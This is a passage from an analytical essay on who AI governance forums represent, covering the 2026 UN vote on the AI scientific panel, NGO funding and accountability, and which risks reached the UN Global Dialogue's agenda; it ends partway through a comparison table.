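The General Assembly's vote on the scientific panel is the clearest act of authorisation in any of these forums. On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted for the forty nominees, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group of 77, whose speaker regretted that there was a vote, so the bloc's position evidently did not bind its members.

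The other 72 of the UN's 193 members, or 37%, did not record a vote. Envoy argues that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent and that in diplomacy absence "often signals quiet dissatisfaction". If so, the panel has much less Southern support than the result suggests. The table compares the vote with two other occasions.

| Occasion | States taking part | States missing, of 193 |
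|---|---|---|
| Assembly vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, previous session | 134 | 59 |
| Assembly vote on the AI panel, February 2026 | 121 | 72 |
| Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Up to 163 | At least 30 |

The first row comes from a United Nations record of an unrelated vote of 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Fifty-nine states were absent from that vote, 13 fewer than from the AI vote, which suggests that a large number of absences is not unusual. But a single comparison can't establish what is normal, particularly as some states may have had political reasons to avoid voting on a text about a group that includes Russia.

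The absent states' later attendance is more informative. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries in Geneva. If all of them were UN members, at most 30 members stayed away, so at least 42 of the 72 states absent in February sent a delegation five months later to a meeting where the panel presented its first report. That minimum would be slightly lower if the 163 include observers. The participation of so many absentees makes a silent boycott less likely, although a government could dislike the panel and still attend the Dialogue, as the United States did.

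There is also little sign of resentment among states that did not get a member. Only 37 countries have a national on the panel, and one of them, the United States, voted no, so at least 81 of the 117 votes in favour came from countries without one. The Assembly had created the panel by consensus the previous August, when any of the 72 could have objected.

Suspended voting rights explain only a small part of this. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote when its unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two years. At the same meeting in February, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo had paid enough to fall below that limit. All three belong to the Group of 77, so the rule affects Southern states in particular. But it usually applies to fewer than a dozen members at a time, too few to account for all 72.

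Small missions are a better explanation. If a handful of diplomats cover the whole UN, they will miss votes, especially when the result is not in doubt. This would produce the pattern Envoy describes, with small islands and small African states absent and rich countries present. The pattern can't count as evidence of dissatisfaction, because overwork predicts it equally well.

A few governments may also have stayed away because the United States had asked for a recorded vote and they did not want to oppose it publicly. Their absence would then be political, but would reflect caution about Washington rather than unhappiness with the panel. Separating these motives would require comparing each state's absence that day with its attendance at other votes. Missing this vote might have been a message from a state that hardly ever misses one, but not from an island state that misses half of them.

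From the evidence so far, most of the 72 were probably absent for ordinary reasons, but their absence is not consent. The panel has a valid mandate because the Assembly decides by a majority of those who vote, and 61% of the Assembly's members explicitly approved the panel.

### Why states have a claim, and where it fails

Governments have a better claim to represent populations than anyone else in these forums. They have legal authority to commit their countries, which professors and charities lack. They are also responsible for everyone in the territory, including people who have never heard of AI. Unlike an NGO, which can choose its cause, a government has to weigh a rural clinic's need for electricity against a university's need for computing power.

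Government delegates can also act on what they say. Indonesia's minister told the Dialogue that a 2025 regulation delays children's access to high-risk platforms until the age of 16, and that platforms had reportedly deactivated five million accounts in five months. An expert panel could not have issued such a regulation. It came from the president, which also shows how much a government can do without parliament.

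A government's legal authority to speak for a country comes from control of the state, so Mali's generals have it as fully as India's elected cabinet. Even a government elected by a majority may neglect a minority, which has no separate seat in Geneva. The Group of 77's July statement opposed discrimination in general terms but did not mention women, Indigenous peoples or speakers of minority languages. Whether such groups' concerns are raised can then depend on individual ministers, such as Namibia's, who spoke about the use of AI in violence against women.

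Governments also have interests of their own. Several used their few minutes in Geneva to attract investors. Zimbabwe's minister advertised special economic zones, and Thailand's minister invited the UN and all its members to use his country as a "sandbox", a place to test rules and systems under supervision. Thais might gain jobs or better public services, but they would also be the people others tested these rules and systems on, and the minister did not explain how they would have a say.

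Surveillance is the hardest case because the state itself may be the danger. A government can speak sincerely for its citizens when it asks for cheaper computing power, since both want it. But it has a conflict of interest over whether police should use facial recognition at a protest, and it may least want to hear from the people most at risk. Delegates therefore have a stronger claim to represent their populations when they ask other countries for something than when the risk comes from their own government.

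## Whom non-governmental organisations speak for and who pays them

A civil society group can raise matters that a government delegate may prefer to leave out, such as police use of facial recognition, but hardly anyone votes for such groups. *Pathways to inclusion*, a policy brief from the ethics foundation Globethics, describes civil society as "rooted in communities and accountable to the public interest". Anyone can test the first claim by asking an organisation which communities it is rooted in, and some have a good answer. The second claim is harder to test, because it is members, boards and funders who can dismiss a director or end a grant.

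### Votes, contact, expertise and a shared cause

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have quite different grounds for speaking on other people's behalf.

| Type | Basis of its claim | Who can usually remove its leaders | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership body, such as a union | Votes | Its members | Speaks only for those who joined |
| Service or community group | Daily contact | A board | People who depend on the group may not dare to complain |
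| Research institute | Expertise | A board or a university | The people it studies have no say in its conclusions |
| Advocacy network | A shared cause | Member organisations, if its rules allow | Stands several steps away from any individual |

A union comes closest to authorisation in Pitkin's sense, because its members choose who speaks for them and can change their choice. TIME reported that in May 2023 more than 150 people who had screened material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Its mandate is narrow, since moderators are a tiny share of the Africans whom AI affects, and it has little money of its own. TIME had found in 2022 that some Facebook moderators in Nairobi took home about $1.50 an hour, and dues from such wages will not pay for much international travel. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that relies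 on donations, has supported the moderators' court cases against Meta.

A group learns things from working directly with people that it couldn't learn from their votes. The Indian organisation Karya, for example, pays people in villages to record and label speech for AI systems, so it hears about low pay and confusing tasks before any ministry does. But because Karya pays these workers, they have a reason to soften their complaints.

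The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG)'s *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes questions that this Cape Town-linked institute added to a national survey of South Africans aged 16 and over. About two-thirds of the 3,095 respondents had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to. Few governments know as much about their own citizens' views, but the respondents did not ask GCG to speak for them.

The survey result poses a difficulty for all four types of organisation. At a roundtable in New Delhi, GCG's legal director, Mark Gaffley, suggested that African populations may be some way from being able to define what they want from AI, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). People can hardly instruct or correct a spokesperson on a subject they have barely heard of. This gives organisations a reason to speak for them, but also makes it easy to misrepresent them.

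### Who can remove the director

Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, has studied digital policy across the continent for two decades. It is a non-profit company that lists Canada's IDRC, the Swedish aid agency Sida, Mozilla, and the Open Society and Shuttleworth foundations among its long-standing donors. It has also done commissioned work for UN bodies and development banks, and advised the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa. In January 2025 Research ICT Africa (2025) announced that its board had chosen Pria Chetty to succeed the founding director, Alison Gillwald. Gillwald was apparently on the board herself, since she endorsed the appointment as a board member in *RIA welcomes Pria Chetty as Executive Director Designate*. Think tank boards ordinarily choose the director, but this means that the people whose internet use the institute measures had no part in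 the choice.

Digital Futures Lab, in Goa, India, calls itself a "research and advisory firm", but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Futures Lab* (2023) calls it a research network, and CeRAI's *Urvashi Aneja*, a profile of its founder, calls it a collective. Networks and collectives often have members with a vote, while a firm answers to its owners and clients. The Civic Tech Field Guide entry, last updated in 2023, lists the Omidyar Network, the Rockefeller Foundation, the German development agency GIZ and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation among the lab's partners. Partners aren't necessarily funders, though for a small research organisation they often are. Aneja also wrote about AI and climate change with a Rockefeller official, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Urvashi Aneja* page.

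*Gathoni Ireri*, Tech Policy Press' profile of a researcher at the ILINA Program, describes ILINA as an AI governance organisation in Kenya. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge who works on the role Southern countries can play in governing catastrophic AI risk, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. The American funder Open Philanthropy gave Abungu $294,000 for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight. The grant's description does not mention ILINA. A grant to an individual sets up a direct relationship between funder and organiser, with no members in between.

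The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) has the most democratic structure of the international organisations discussed here. Its several dozen member organisations, from both South and North, form a council that elects the board, and the board appoints the executive director. Only organisations vote, so a user of a community internet network in Brazil has a say only if the local member organisation gives her one. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, has long been one of APC's main funders, so APC also answers to Swedish taxpayers for part of its budget.

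IT for Change, a research and advocacy group in Bengaluru, belongs to APC but has no mass membership of its own and draws its influence from bringing others together. It took part in three consultations held by the New Delhi summit's working groups, and hosted a roundtable for more than forty organisations on minimum conditions for AI development. It has received IDRC grants for research on online violence against women. Its location and staff are Southern, and its criticism of large technology companies goes well beyond what most governments will say. Its structure gives Indians outside its circle no regular way to express whether they share that criticism.

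Derechos Digitales also belongs to APC, which published the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), and to a second coalition, the Global South Alliance. Because memberships overlap in this way, anyone who measures support for a demand by adding up the members of every coalition behind it may count the same organisation two or three times.

### The network launched in New Delhi

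Digital Futures Lab launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026 with GCG, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, the International Innovation Corps, and CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Aneja argued that civil society groups work close to where people use AI and so notice risks that laboratory tests miss. She also expected that many Southern countries would not have their own safety institutes soon.

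The network announced five projects for its first year. Members are to build tests of how well models work in several languages, classify gender-related AI harms, and help governments write safety requirements into purchasing contracts. They are also to study better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs, and check whether language models meet doctors' needs. In May 2026 the network added a Global South AI Safety Report, due before the 2027 Geneva summit (Digital Futures Lab, *Issue #32*, 2026). Kalika Bali and the UN panel's Vukosi Marivate co-chair the report.

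The Global Center on AI Governance describes the network as led by civil society and as bringing together fifteen organisations from Africa, India and Latin America, but the membership is more mixed. The Khazanah Research Institute is in Malaysia, whose sovereign wealth fund set it up. At least four members are American or belong to an American institution: the Collective Intelligence Project, the online safety non-profit ROOST, the University of Chicago's International Innovation Corps, and the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT services company. No member is a trade union. This does not make the research less useful, and a company laboratory may have engineers whom charities can't afford. But a delegate who quotes the network as the voice of Southern civil society claims more than its membership supports.

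India's government also helped shape the network. Abhishek Singh, who leads the government's AI mission, said at the launch that his team had begun discussing the idea with Aneja some months earlier. He hoped the network would help companies keep promises they had just made in New Delhi to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Aneja presented the first project as a response to those promises. A government can evidently influence an NGO's programme by offering it attention, a platform and a ready-made task, even without a grant.

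Aneja named no funder in her speech. The other speakers included an official of the Gates Foundation, which funds GCG, and executives from Microsoft and Cognizant. The network's later submission to the UN Dialogue still asked for independent evaluation instead of reliance on companies' reports about themselves, and for attention to concentrated power. The submission might have gone further if companies had not been among the speakers.

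Balaraman Ravindran, who heads CeRAI, pointed out at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. They will probably still compete for the same few people. Global Network Initiative's *Our Advisors for MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* lists thirteen advisers to GNI and CCG's consultation project around the summit, including Aneja, Chetty and Ravindran. Five of the thirteen came from Indian organisations and one, Chetty, from an African organisation. People who are good at this work keep being invited, which makes it easy to mistake a small group of colleagues for representatives of a whole region.

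### From a grant to a statement

Funding for work presented at AI forums usually passes through several organisations. A government or foundation announces a priority, a programme invites proposals, and a regional institute wins a grant. The institute then hires researchers, publishes a report and sends someone to present it. When a delegate quotes the report in Geneva, the only sign of the original funder may be a logo on the back cover.

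The best-documented funding comes from the Canadian and British governments, which support several of the most visible African contributions to international AI policy. The money goes through AI for Development (AI4D), a joint programme of IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry. AI4D pays for GCG's two largest projects, an African observatory on responsible AI and the Global Index on Responsible AI. For the index's second edition, GCG recruited more than 150 researchers, who gathered over 100,000 pieces of data about how countries govern AI. GCG planned the launch to coincide with the UN Dialogue in Geneva. AI4D also supports the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which GCG runs with the University of Cape Town, and the work of Marivate and two other members of the UN panel.

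These funders have purposes of their own. IDRC's *Annual Report 2024-2025* describes a mandate to support research that improves lives and advances "Canada's international assistance priorities". The two aims often coincide, but a Canadian minister can change only the priorities. In Ghana, the connection between aid and policy is even more direct. According to FCDO, the British foreign ministry, the scientist who leads RAIL, a laboratory Britain supports through AI4D, contributed to Ghana's AI strategy. FCDO's regional office in Ghana also gives the scientist separate money to deepen the laboratory's policy work. Ghana is surely better off with advice from a local scientist than from a consultant flown in from London, but Ghanaians should know that a foreign ministry pays for part of it.

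Private foundations also attach purposes to their money. The Gates Foundation's *Research ICT Africa* (2021) records a grant to the institute, awarded in October 2021, of $2,999,490 over 62 months, about $580,000 a year, for surveys of digital inclusion with a major focus on gender. The grant could affect which questions the institute had the staff to answer when AI became an international issue, even though the foundation awarded it a year before ChatGPT appeared and can't have meant to influence its position on chatbots.

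AI safety philanthropy is a smaller part of the Southern field. Its leading funder, Open Philanthropy, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Besides the African fellowship, Open Philanthropy paid for research scholarships in Argentina. It has given much larger sums to British organisations. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records one such grant, and another went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks.

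| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Britain | About $5.1 million | General support |
| London Initiative for Safe AI, Britain | About $1.6 million | General support |
| Cecil Abungu, for students across Africa | $294,000 | One fellowship |
| AI Safety Argentina | $77,000 | Scholarships |

Four grants are too few to show how the funder divides its money between North and South, but they illustrate the difference between general and restricted funding, which matters as much as the size of a grant. An organisation with general support can decide what to work on and change its mind partway through, whereas one with a grant for a fellowship on longtermism has to spend the money on that fellowship.

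Technology companies tend to commission specific pieces of work. In 2025 Google commissioned GCG to design model rules for testing AI under supervision and a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, which oversee how companies such as Google handle personal data. Meta's regional public policy team commissioned a report on how governments in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye could align their approaches to AI. The Global Center on AI Governance had also done a study funded by Meta the year before. The Google-funded toolkit covers accountability and dispute resolution, which regulators badly need to learn about, and Google's involvement doesn't show that the contents favour the company. But this is the clearest conflict of interest among the grants and contracts described here, because Google is paying to train regulators and has a stake in how strict they are.

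GCG describes both commissions openly, but its annual report lists Google and Meta as partners rather than funders. The listed funders are two Northern governments' agencies, GIZ, two foundations and South Africa's science ministry.

Travel sponsorship is even less transparent. GNI and CCG, which helped experts travel to New Delhi, credited their sponsors in platinum, gold, silver and bronze tiers, according to Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026). An expert whose ticket is bought with pooled money can't easily tell which sponsor paid for it. This protects her from pressure by any one sponsor, but it also makes it harder to question her about her funding.

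### Upward and downward accountability

The development scholars Michael Edwards and David Hulme gave the standard account of this problem in the 1990s, when governments were channelling more aid through NGOs. In *Too Close for Comfort?* (1996) they distinguished "upward" accountability, to donors, trustees and governments, from "downward" accountability, to partners, staff, supporters and the people an organisation is meant to help. They feared that dependence on official aid would make NGOs more accountable upward and less accountable downward.

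This can happen even without bad intentions on the donor's part. A grant agreement lists activities, deadlines and reports, and the donor can withhold the next payment if a report is late. The organisation faces no comparable penalty if a village thinks the project is useless, so it learns to do what it can report. It hires people who write good proposals in English, and over several grants it comes to resemble the organisations its donors find easy to fund. Edwards and Hulme expected this to harm performance and legitimacy as well as accountability, though they admitted the available evidence was thin.

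GCG's annual report illustrates the upward half of the theory. Its nine highlights of the year include 97 independent sources that cited its work, more than 45 publications, over 70 speaking engagements by a team of 13, and 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts. A donor can easily read these figures, but none of them records a change GCG made because Africans outside the profession asked for it. The downward half is partly present, since GCG also holds "learning circles" in which community organisations help to classify AI harms to women. These give the organisations some influence over the findings but no power over the institute.

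Later researchers have looked for the effects that Edwards and Hulme predicted. *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors* (Khaldoun AbouAssi, 2013) compares how four Lebanese environmental NGOs reacted when a donor changed its priorities. Their responses ranged from giving up the money to adopting the donor's new priorities. Such a close comparison can explain each group's reaction, but four organisations in one country are too few to establish which reaction is typical.

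Sarah Bush worked on a larger scale in *The Taming of Democracy Assistance* (2015), combining data on American-funded projects in many countries with fieldwork in Jordan and Tunisia. She found that projects had moved away from confronting dictators toward work whose results are easy to count, and she attributed much of this shift to professional organisations competing for grants. Because she studied groups that exist to promote democracy abroad, her findings may overstate how much this competition affects a university institute with teaching income.

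Edwards and Hulme returned to the subject in 2015 with Nicola Banks, reviewing other people's research, and concluded that most NGOs still had weak roots in the societies they worked in. None of these studies covers AI policy, which has newer organisations and more company funding than the fields they do cover.

All such research has to account for selection, because donors look for groups that already share their aims and groups apply to donors who might fund them. A funder and its grantee will therefore often agree even if neither has influenced the other. For example, an African student who already worried about catastrophic risk would have been more likely than others to apply for Abungu's fellowship.

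Funding alone doesn't prove that a funder influences an organisation, but other evidence could come close to proving it. One example would be an organisation whose priorities changed soon after a grant began and changed back when it ended, while those of similar organisations without the grant stayed the same. Another would be successive drafts showing that a funder removed a criticism. Researchers could also compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed it, if the funder disclosed its scores. If a group publicly criticised its funder and still had its grant renewed, that would be evidence against influence.

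It is hard to tell how far donors prompted GCG's recent turn to AI safety. Its researcher Samuel Segun led a paper proposing an African agenda for AI safety before the multi-year grant for the African Hub, which suggests that the interest came first. Yet IDRC and Britain were already funding GCG's main projects, Britain had made AI safety a diplomatic priority at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and an institute can write a paper partly to show that it is ready for a grant. GCG did not simply adopt the summit's agenda, since the paper's list of harms includes surveillance, job losses and environmental damage. Most plausibly, GCG's researchers decided what "safety" should mean after donors had made it worth working on.

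AI Safety South Africa helped to run the New Delhi roundtable at which Gaffley spoke, and one of the moderators, Michelle Malonza, works for ILINA. Organisations of this kind belong to a field that grew up around catastrophic risks, yet the invited speakers mostly put present harms first. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI but considered threats to democracy and human agency more urgent. The organisers could have invited speakers who shared the field's original concerns, so the panel is some evidence that such groups do not only repeat their funders' priorities. It does not show which topics they choose when they write funding proposals.

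### What the aid cuts changed

In early 2025 the Trump administration froze American foreign aid. By March it had cancelled more than four-fifths of the programmes run by USAID, the country's aid agency, which it closed in July. Many State Department grants to digital rights groups also stopped. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, mainly to pay for defence.

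African AI policy work lost some, but not all, of its funding. FCDO describes a group of funders that coordinate their AI work in developing countries, listing Britain, IDRC, the Gates Foundation and GIZ, "with previous involvement from USAID". The title of CIPESA's report for 2025 refers to a "changing funding and policy landscape". Figures for the whole field are scarce, partly because the smallest groups close without publishing anything.

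New money for AI continued to arrive while other aid shrank. At the New Delhi summit, speakers announced British support for a computing cluster at the University of Cape Town and a new observatory for Asia, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*. Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and the AI4D partners also announced a multi-million-pound fund for African language technology. An organisation that used to work on internet shutdowns or rural connectivity now has a strong incentive to describe its work as AI governance. If many do so, their priorities will have shifted towards what donors fund, as the theory predicts, even if no donor asked them to change.

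The cuts also leave fewer kinds of funder. With USAID gone and Britain's budget falling, foundations and technology companies probably provide a larger share of the remaining money. Coordination among the remaining funders reduces paperwork for applicants, but an institute that displeases one funder may then lose favour with the others. Having several funders who disagree with each other helps protect an NGO, but this is hard to maintain when money is short.

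### Foreign money, domestic money and the law

Donors' defenders can reasonably argue that a farmer in Malawi would be no better represented without foreign grants. Forus' *AI and Civil Society* (2025) reports from a discussion among civil society organisations that many already lack the funds and research staff to take part in AI policy. Without foreign grants, most of the Southern organisations in Geneva and New Delhi would not have attended, leaving the meetings to governments and companies.

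Domestic funding creates dependence too. A ministry that funds an institute can cancel the grant after a critical report, and the institute may have no other funder in the country. Rich individuals are an option in some places. The EkStep Foundation, which had an adviser on GNI and CCG's project, is funded by the family of Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT company Infosys and built India's biometric identity system. His money is Indian, but he is hardly neutral about digital identity. Groups that criticise their own government may be more independent with a funder beyond that government's reach.

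Many governments have restricted foreign funding of non-governmental organisations. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted such restrictions between 1993 and 2012. They also studied Ethiopia, where a 2009 law barred organisations from working on human rights if they received more than 10% of their income from abroad. Most local human rights groups disappeared, and the survivors renamed themselves or moved to safer subjects. Most "briefcase NGOs", which existed mainly to collect grants, also disappeared. The law therefore removed some organisations that represented nobody, along with many of those best able to criticise the state. Ethiopia replaced it in 2019.

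India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act matters more for AI forums because India has hosted a summit and is home to several of the organisations described above. An Indian NGO needs government registration or permission before it can accept foreign donations. Amendments in 2020 capped administrative spending at 20% of foreign contributions and barred recipients from passing them on to other organisations. A network led from India therefore can't receive one large foreign grant and share it among its Indian members, as coalitions elsewhere do. Each member needs its own permission and grant, which favours large organisations with good lawyers.

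Amnesty International closed its Indian operation in September 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts. The Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in Delhi, lost access to foreign funding when the government suspended its registration in 2023 and then cancelled it. The government accused both of breaking the rules, and they denied it. The government defends the law as protection against foreign interference in Indian politics, a concern that most states share to some degree. But officials have wide discretion over registrations, so organisations that depend on registration have reason to be careful about what they publish. This is also a form of upward accountability, to the home government rather than to a donor.

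A researcher may ask whom an organisation represents in order to judge how much weight its statements deserve, while a ministry may ask the same question to discredit a critic. The two motives can be told apart by what answer the questioner would accept. A published list of funders and a complaints procedure should satisfy the researcher, but might not satisfy a government that objects to the criticism itself.

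Expertise gives some organisations a claim to speak for people that does not depend on votes or on who funds them. At the launch of the New Delhi network, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman telling an AI health service that her waters have broken. In some local languages the expression for this literally means having thrown away water, and a system that translates it word for word could miss an emergency. An expert who gets that error corrected serves women who did not elect her and have never heard of her, but who would probably be grateful. In Pitkin's terms, she is acting in their interest. This works best when nearly everyone affected would want the same thing. When they would disagree, for instance about whether a clinic should use the system at all, an expert's knowledge of the language is not a basis for taking one side.

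### Asking Northern organisations the same questions

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the London Initiative for Safe AI depend on donations. Voters chose neither of them, nor the Californian universities, charities and institutes that regularly speak at AI forums. Yet hosts seldom ask a London think tank whom it represents. They invite it for its knowledge, but they often invite a think tank from Nairobi to supply "the African perspective". The guest from Nairobi then has to defend a claim to represent Africa that she may never have made.

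Northern organisations also shape how Southern views reach the forums. The study behind the Forus discussion gathered opinions in twelve Southern countries and was published by the aid charity CARE International and the consultancy Accenture. The CADE project, which has produced useful reports on the UN Dialogue, is a consortium of nine organisations with EU funding. According to iAfrica, a researcher at the University of Bremen coordinates a project to develop "decolonial" and "Pan-African" frameworks for governing AI, with three African and transnational civil society organisations as partners. Such projects pay Southern researchers and often produce good work, but the organisation that holds the grant usually decides the timetable and approves the final text.

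Leaders also move between North and South. GCG's chief executive, Rachel Adams, became a research professor and executive director of a centre at Cambridge in January 2026, and its executive director, Fola Adeleke, took a post at a Canadian university in August 2025. Both appointments reflect well on a young institute, but they make it harder to divide organisations into Northern and Southern and expect only the Southern ones to prove their local ties.

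Under a fair rule, every organisation at a forum would disclose its funders, including companies that commission work, the people who can remove its leaders, and the group it claims to speak for. An institute that claims only expertise could leave the last item blank. The rule would most burden small organisations and people in danger at home, who may need to keep a donor's name confidential. Organisers could take those details in private, as long as they applied the exception on the same terms to a group in Bengaluru and a group in Brussels.

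## Whose risks reach the agenda

At the UN Dialogue in Geneva, Costa Rica's speaker asked governments to make progress on several technical matters before they meet again in May 2027. These included comparable risk categories, compatible AI incident reporting and methods for testing models in many languages, according to an automatic UN transcript. Calls for wider participation usually assume that such requests have an effect. The hypothesis is that changing who takes part changes which risks a forum names, researchers study, and governments and companies act on.

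The best test would compare two forums with the same host, year and task but different members. No such pair exists. The next best evidence would be a series of drafts in which a Southern participant added a risk and the final text kept it. Texts that changed under much the same participants, or stayed the same under different ones, would count against the hypothesis. Naming a risk, studying it and acting on it also need separate evidence, because naming it takes only a sentence, while studying it requires paid staff and acting on it may cost a company money or reduce a ministry's power.

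### Answers to a questionnaire

The UN's consultation before the Dialogue is the broadest evidence of what different participants wanted to discuss. It had drawn 1,532 written submissions by the deadline of 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations. Each submitter could choose up to four of seven listed themes as priorities. Davison (2026) reports in *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

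Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call this a "split" in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, and ask which aim international bodies should put first. The result supports a weaker conclusion, because submitters ticked themes without ranking them. The theme that came first was presumably the one with the most ticks, and a government that ticked both capacity-building and safety would count towards both totals. Someone who picked four of the seven themes at random would include any given theme 57% of the time, so the gap between first and third place could be small. Neither Davison nor the briefing gives percentages.

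The ranking also does not show that the South wants development and the North worries about safety, because it compares governments with everyone else. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Many of those who chose safety were therefore probably Southern, although "Asia" includes Japan and South Korea. The form recorded each submitter's region, as the OECD's submission (2026) shows, so the UN could settle the question by publishing the ranking for each region.

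Submitters also selected themselves. A full answer required up to ten essays of 300 words each, which is easier for organisations with policy staff than for a union of content moderators. The number of submissions also doesn't measure the number of people behind them. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* followed consultations with several experts and institutions on the continent, but it counts as one submission, as a letter from a private individual would. The same opinion can also appear several times. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members include Research ICT Africa and the Media Foundation for West Africa, criticised "AI safety" in a sentence nearly identical to one from another coalition, the Global South Alliance.

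### What submitters meant by safety

The safety theme on the form was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and submitters understood it very differently. CCIA (2026), an American association of technology companies, ticked that theme but not human rights or transparency. It then proposed grouping all three themes under "AI Safety".

The Global South Alliance's submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), named safety as a priority for almost the opposite reason. The alliance argued that trustworthiness has to include democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical reliability. It also asked the Dialogue to "move beyond a narrow focus on 'AI safety'" seen at past summits and address harms that people in the South already suffer. Some of the support for safety in the UN's count therefore came from critics of how AI summits had used the term.

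CCG and GNI (2026) wanted the Dialogue to look beyond nuclear and biological dangers and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They also asked for attention to the exploitation of data labellers, who sort and annotate the material used to train models. Their contrast is slightly overstated, since the Bletchley declaration had singled out cybersecurity as a frontier risk in 2023. The Global Digital Justice Forum even cited the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley, as evidence that AI harms are growing, before discussing the shortcomings of voluntary measures.

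The ranking therefore shows that groups outside government, many of them probably Southern, wanted protection from AI as well as access to it. It doesn't show how many of them worried about catastrophic risk.

### What the coalitions asked for

The Global South Alliance mainly asked for "red lines", or agreed bans on certain uses of AI, and for a way to put moratoria into practice. It warned of "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental systems in countries without rules against them. It also raised AI's effects on children, the environment, working conditions and violence against women. On data centres, it cited the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty that gives people rights to information and participation in environmental decisions.

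The Global South Alliance did not list capacity-building among its four priorities, but it still asked for capacity-building funds and a way to track them. In July, its *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) asked more specifically for funding for multilingual tests, locally relevant benchmarks, independent audits and regional testing facilities. The alliance wanted institutions and civil society groups from developing countries to lead this work, which would examine AI systems before they are used in areas such as welfare, health, migration and policing. The request covered both capacity and safety, which the UN's form treated as separate themes.

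The Global Digital Justice Forum asked for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations. Under this principle, every country has duties, but those that contributed most to a problem and can best afford to solve it should do more. Applied to AI, it would place most of the burden on the few countries where companies build the leading models.

After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions asked for protection from present and catastrophic dangers in the same list. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they wanted the co-chairs' summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI with lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. The list doesn't show which of these prohibitions the coalitions would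 give up first.

### From the submissions to the summary

IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* described the co-chairs' draft programme while the UN was still inviting submissions. The draft already put AI's opportunities first and the "AI divide" between countries second, as the final programme did. The submissions may have influenced the details, but they can't explain that order. Governments were also holding their own consultations with the co-chairs at the time, which gave them a more direct way to shape the programme.

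The Dialogue had four thematic discussions: opportunities, the AI divide, safety and human rights. The co-chairs' summary then listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces:

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks
- the need for investment to close gaps in computing power, skills and institutions
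- human rights, and especially the protection of children
- international cooperation, including rules that work across borders

The list has no separate area for safety, although most non-government groups had put it first. Capacity, the governments' first choice, appears in both of the first two areas. This is the clearest sign in the process of whose priorities reached a text, but it is not conclusive. The list covers what participants seemed to agree on, and they may have discussed safety at length without agreeing.

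At the Dialogue, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for capacity-building, and pressed for a global AI fund and an initiative on environmental transparency. Two of the four concern access and one concerns the environment, so the Southern agenda has at least produced proposals for action in this forum. None of the four would require a developer to test a model before release.

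Aneja and Gupta, both of Digital Futures Lab, object to the focus on access because it assumes that more AI is always desirable and that countries without it simply have a deficit to overcome. In their view, this hides who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads. They also found that the use of AI in war and for domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue. Its mandate excludes military AI but not surveillance. Surveillance may have received little attention because governments did most of the talking, and many of them buy surveillance systems.

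### Six texts compared

The table codes six texts on the same six subjects. For the three summit declarations, it distinguishes main themes from brief mentions. For the longer documents, it covers only main headings and headline findings, so a document marked "no heading" may still discuss the subject. The shares of Southern states are based on the Group of 77's list.

| Text | Southern share | Catastrophic risk | Labour | Language failure | Surveillance | Environment | Access |
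|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
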